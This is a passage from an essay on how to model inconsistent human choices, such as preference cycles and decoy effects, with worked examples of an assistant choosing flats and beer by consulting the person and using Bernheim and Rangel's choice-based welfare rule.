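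Three flats, A (6, 5, 4), B (5, 4, 6) and C (4, 6, 5), each have ratings that total 15. With halving, A scores 13 against B's 10.5, B scores 13 against C's 10.5, and C scores 13 against A's 10.5. Given the same noise, the person chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, each 80% of the time. The person loses nothing through this cycle, because the flats are equally good. But if B's last rating rises to 6.5, B becomes the best of the three, and the person still chooses A over B 75% of the time.

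This argument justifies using the shortcut, but not the preferences it seems to reveal. The person's own ratings contain no cycle, only a tie or a small difference that the shortcut hides. A forecaster should reproduce the shortcut, but an assistant that knows the ratings can add them up without noise, so it has no reason to copy a method for coping with it.

The argument also applies only to people who have such totals. *Do intransitive choices reflect genuinely context-dependent preferences?* argues against explaining intransitive choices as transitive values applied noisily, and suggests that people may compare options one attribute at a time. If so, there may be no hidden total for an assistant to recover.

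### Choices that no context reverses

In 2009, the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a way to judge what is good for someone without first deciding which of their choices are irrational. Under their method, x ranks above y only if the person never chooses y when x is available, whatever else is available and however the options are presented. Where choices conflict, the method leaves the options unranked. An analyst may discard a choice if there is separate evidence that the person misunderstood the options.

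Suppose a shopper always chooses the competitor beer when only the competitor and the target are on offer, but always chooses the target when the decoy is added. The competitor and the target both rank above the decoy, because the shopper never chooses the decoy. Neither ranks above the other, because the shopper has chosen each when the other was available.

A choice from the full menu can resolve a cycle in pairwise choices. If a person chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, the pairs alone seem to rank every option above another. But if they always choose A when all three are on offer, C no longer ranks above A, because the person has chosen A while C was available. A still ranks above B, and B above C. Nothing ranks above A, so it is a reasonable choice. This resolves the cycle without treating any of the pairwise choices as a mistake.

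The rule requires that the person never choose y, so a single slip in a real record can remove a verdict. The modeller should therefore apply the rule to estimated preferences, not raw answers. Recording more contexts can also remove verdicts but cannot add them, and if the person is sensitive to every detail of the display, no verdicts may remain.

Estimating what the person would choose if they made no errors may not fill these gaps, because removing errors of reasoning does not guarantee that the remaining preferences will be consistent. Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden argued in 2016 that many economists imagine a perfectly consistent agent inside each person, whose preferences are distorted by psychological errors before the person acts on them. Yet someone with unlimited attention, intelligence and self-control might still want cake more when it is at the front of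 the counter.

The objection applies directly to smoothing, because the ranking that a Bradley-Terry model fits to a cycle is no evidence of what the person would want on reflection. It applies less to Bernheim and Rangel's basic rule, which allows the answer to be incomplete. The objection also limits what a revision experiment can establish, because a revised choice is still made in a particular context, with the conflict on the screen. The reason to give it extra authority is that the person has seen how their choices fit together, not that it reveals a ranking they had all along.

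### A procedure for each purpose

The right treatment depends on what the model is for and on the kind of inconsistency.

| Inconsistency | Predicting the person | Judging in their place | Acting for them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | Allow for the error rate, without copying individual slips | Remove it | Remove it |
| Change over time | Give recent choices more weight, and include circumstances such as the day | Use their current view, and ask if it is new | Use the preference that fits the circumstances in which they will live with the result |
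| Confirmed cycle | Reproduce it | Keep it if they stand by it after seeing it | Get a choice from the full menu, and don't pay to go round the cycle |
| Context effect | Reproduce it, using the whole menu | Keep it if the other options carry information or change what the choice means | Use any information the other options carry, and otherwise ignore options the person would never pick |

For a cycle or a context effect, a system that judges or acts for the person can work through these steps:

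1. Confirm the inconsistency with repeated answers.
2. Look for a circumstance that explains it, such as the day of the week or politeness to a host.
3. Supply any information that the person may have been inferring from the options, and ask again.
4. If the decision matters enough, show the person the conflicting choices together. Let them change any choice, keep them all, say that it depends on something, or say that they have no preference.
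5. Store the answer as a new case, with the options, the conflict they saw, their reason and the date.
6. If they cannot be asked, use a fixed fallback that does not depend on the order of the options or on decoys.

The wording in step 4 should be neutral, such as "You chose these three flats in these three pairs. Would you change anything?" Someone who is told that their choices are inconsistent may change them just to please the person asking.

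The shopper from the earlier example shows an attraction effect, choosing the $1.80 target beer 40% of the time when the only alternative is the $2.60 competitor and 55% of the time when the decoy is also there. To forecast a choice, the modeller uses the figure for the menu the shopper will face.

An assistant that orders the beer should first find out whether the decoy is informative. The shopper may infer from the decoy's lower rating at the same price that 50 is a good rating for $1.80. The assistant can offer the two original beers again, this time with the usual range of ratings at each price. If the target's share rises to about 55%, the information probably explains the effect, and the assistant should keep providing it. If the share stays near 40%, the assistant can show the shopper both menus and ask which beer they want. Crosetto and Gaudeul let people revise such choices without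 mentioning any rule, and found that the attraction effect declined as people revised them.

If the shopper answers that they would rather have the better beer, the assistant stores this answer and orders the competitor from either menu. If a six-pack is too minor to ask about, Bernheim and Rangel's rule allows either beer, and the assistant could always buy the cheaper one. It should do so with or without the decoy, because otherwise a shop could change the order by listing a beer that nobody buys.

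**A cycle.** Someone looking for a flat has these three options:

| Flat | Rent | Travel time |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1,020 | 20 minutes |
| B | 960 | 30 minutes |
| C | 900 | 40 minutes |

Over ten sessions, the person chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, each in 19 of 20 answers. They seem to ignore a rent difference of 60 but not one of 120. A forecaster should predict the cycle, giving each of these choices a probability of about 95%.

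An assistant that is about to sign a lease should ask. It shows the three choices together and points out that the person took the nearer flat when it cost 60 more and the cheaper one when the difference was 120. The person might reply in several ways:

- "Twenty minutes a day is worth 120." They change one choice, and the ranking becomes A, B, C.
- "I should have paid attention to the 60." They change two choices, and the ranking becomes C, B, A.
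- "I'd still make all three choices." The assistant then asks them to pick one flat from all three, and they pick B.

The first two replies both remove the cycle but lead to opposite rankings, so the assistant could not have guessed the right correction from the choices alone. After the third reply, the assistant rents B and keeps the cycle in the record. If a landlord then offers to swap B for A for a fee of 50, the assistant should refuse, even though the person prefers A in that pair. Accepting every such offer would make the person a money pump, paying repeatedly to go around the cycle. The choice from the full menu stands until the person changes it or a new flat comes up.

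The new case needs to be labelled as a reviewed answer. Suppose the person gave the first reply and now prefers A to C. If the new case counted as an ordinary vote, there would be 19 cases for C and two for A, so C would still get about 90%. That may be a fair forecast, since people do not always act on their second thoughts. For judging and acting, the assistant should follow the reviewed answer whenever it matches the options and circumstances, and use the old cases only for forecasting. It should also ask again some weeks later, because a reviewed answer can itself be a slip. If the person goes back to choosing C over A, the assistant should show them the reviewed answer next to the newer choices and ask which to follow.
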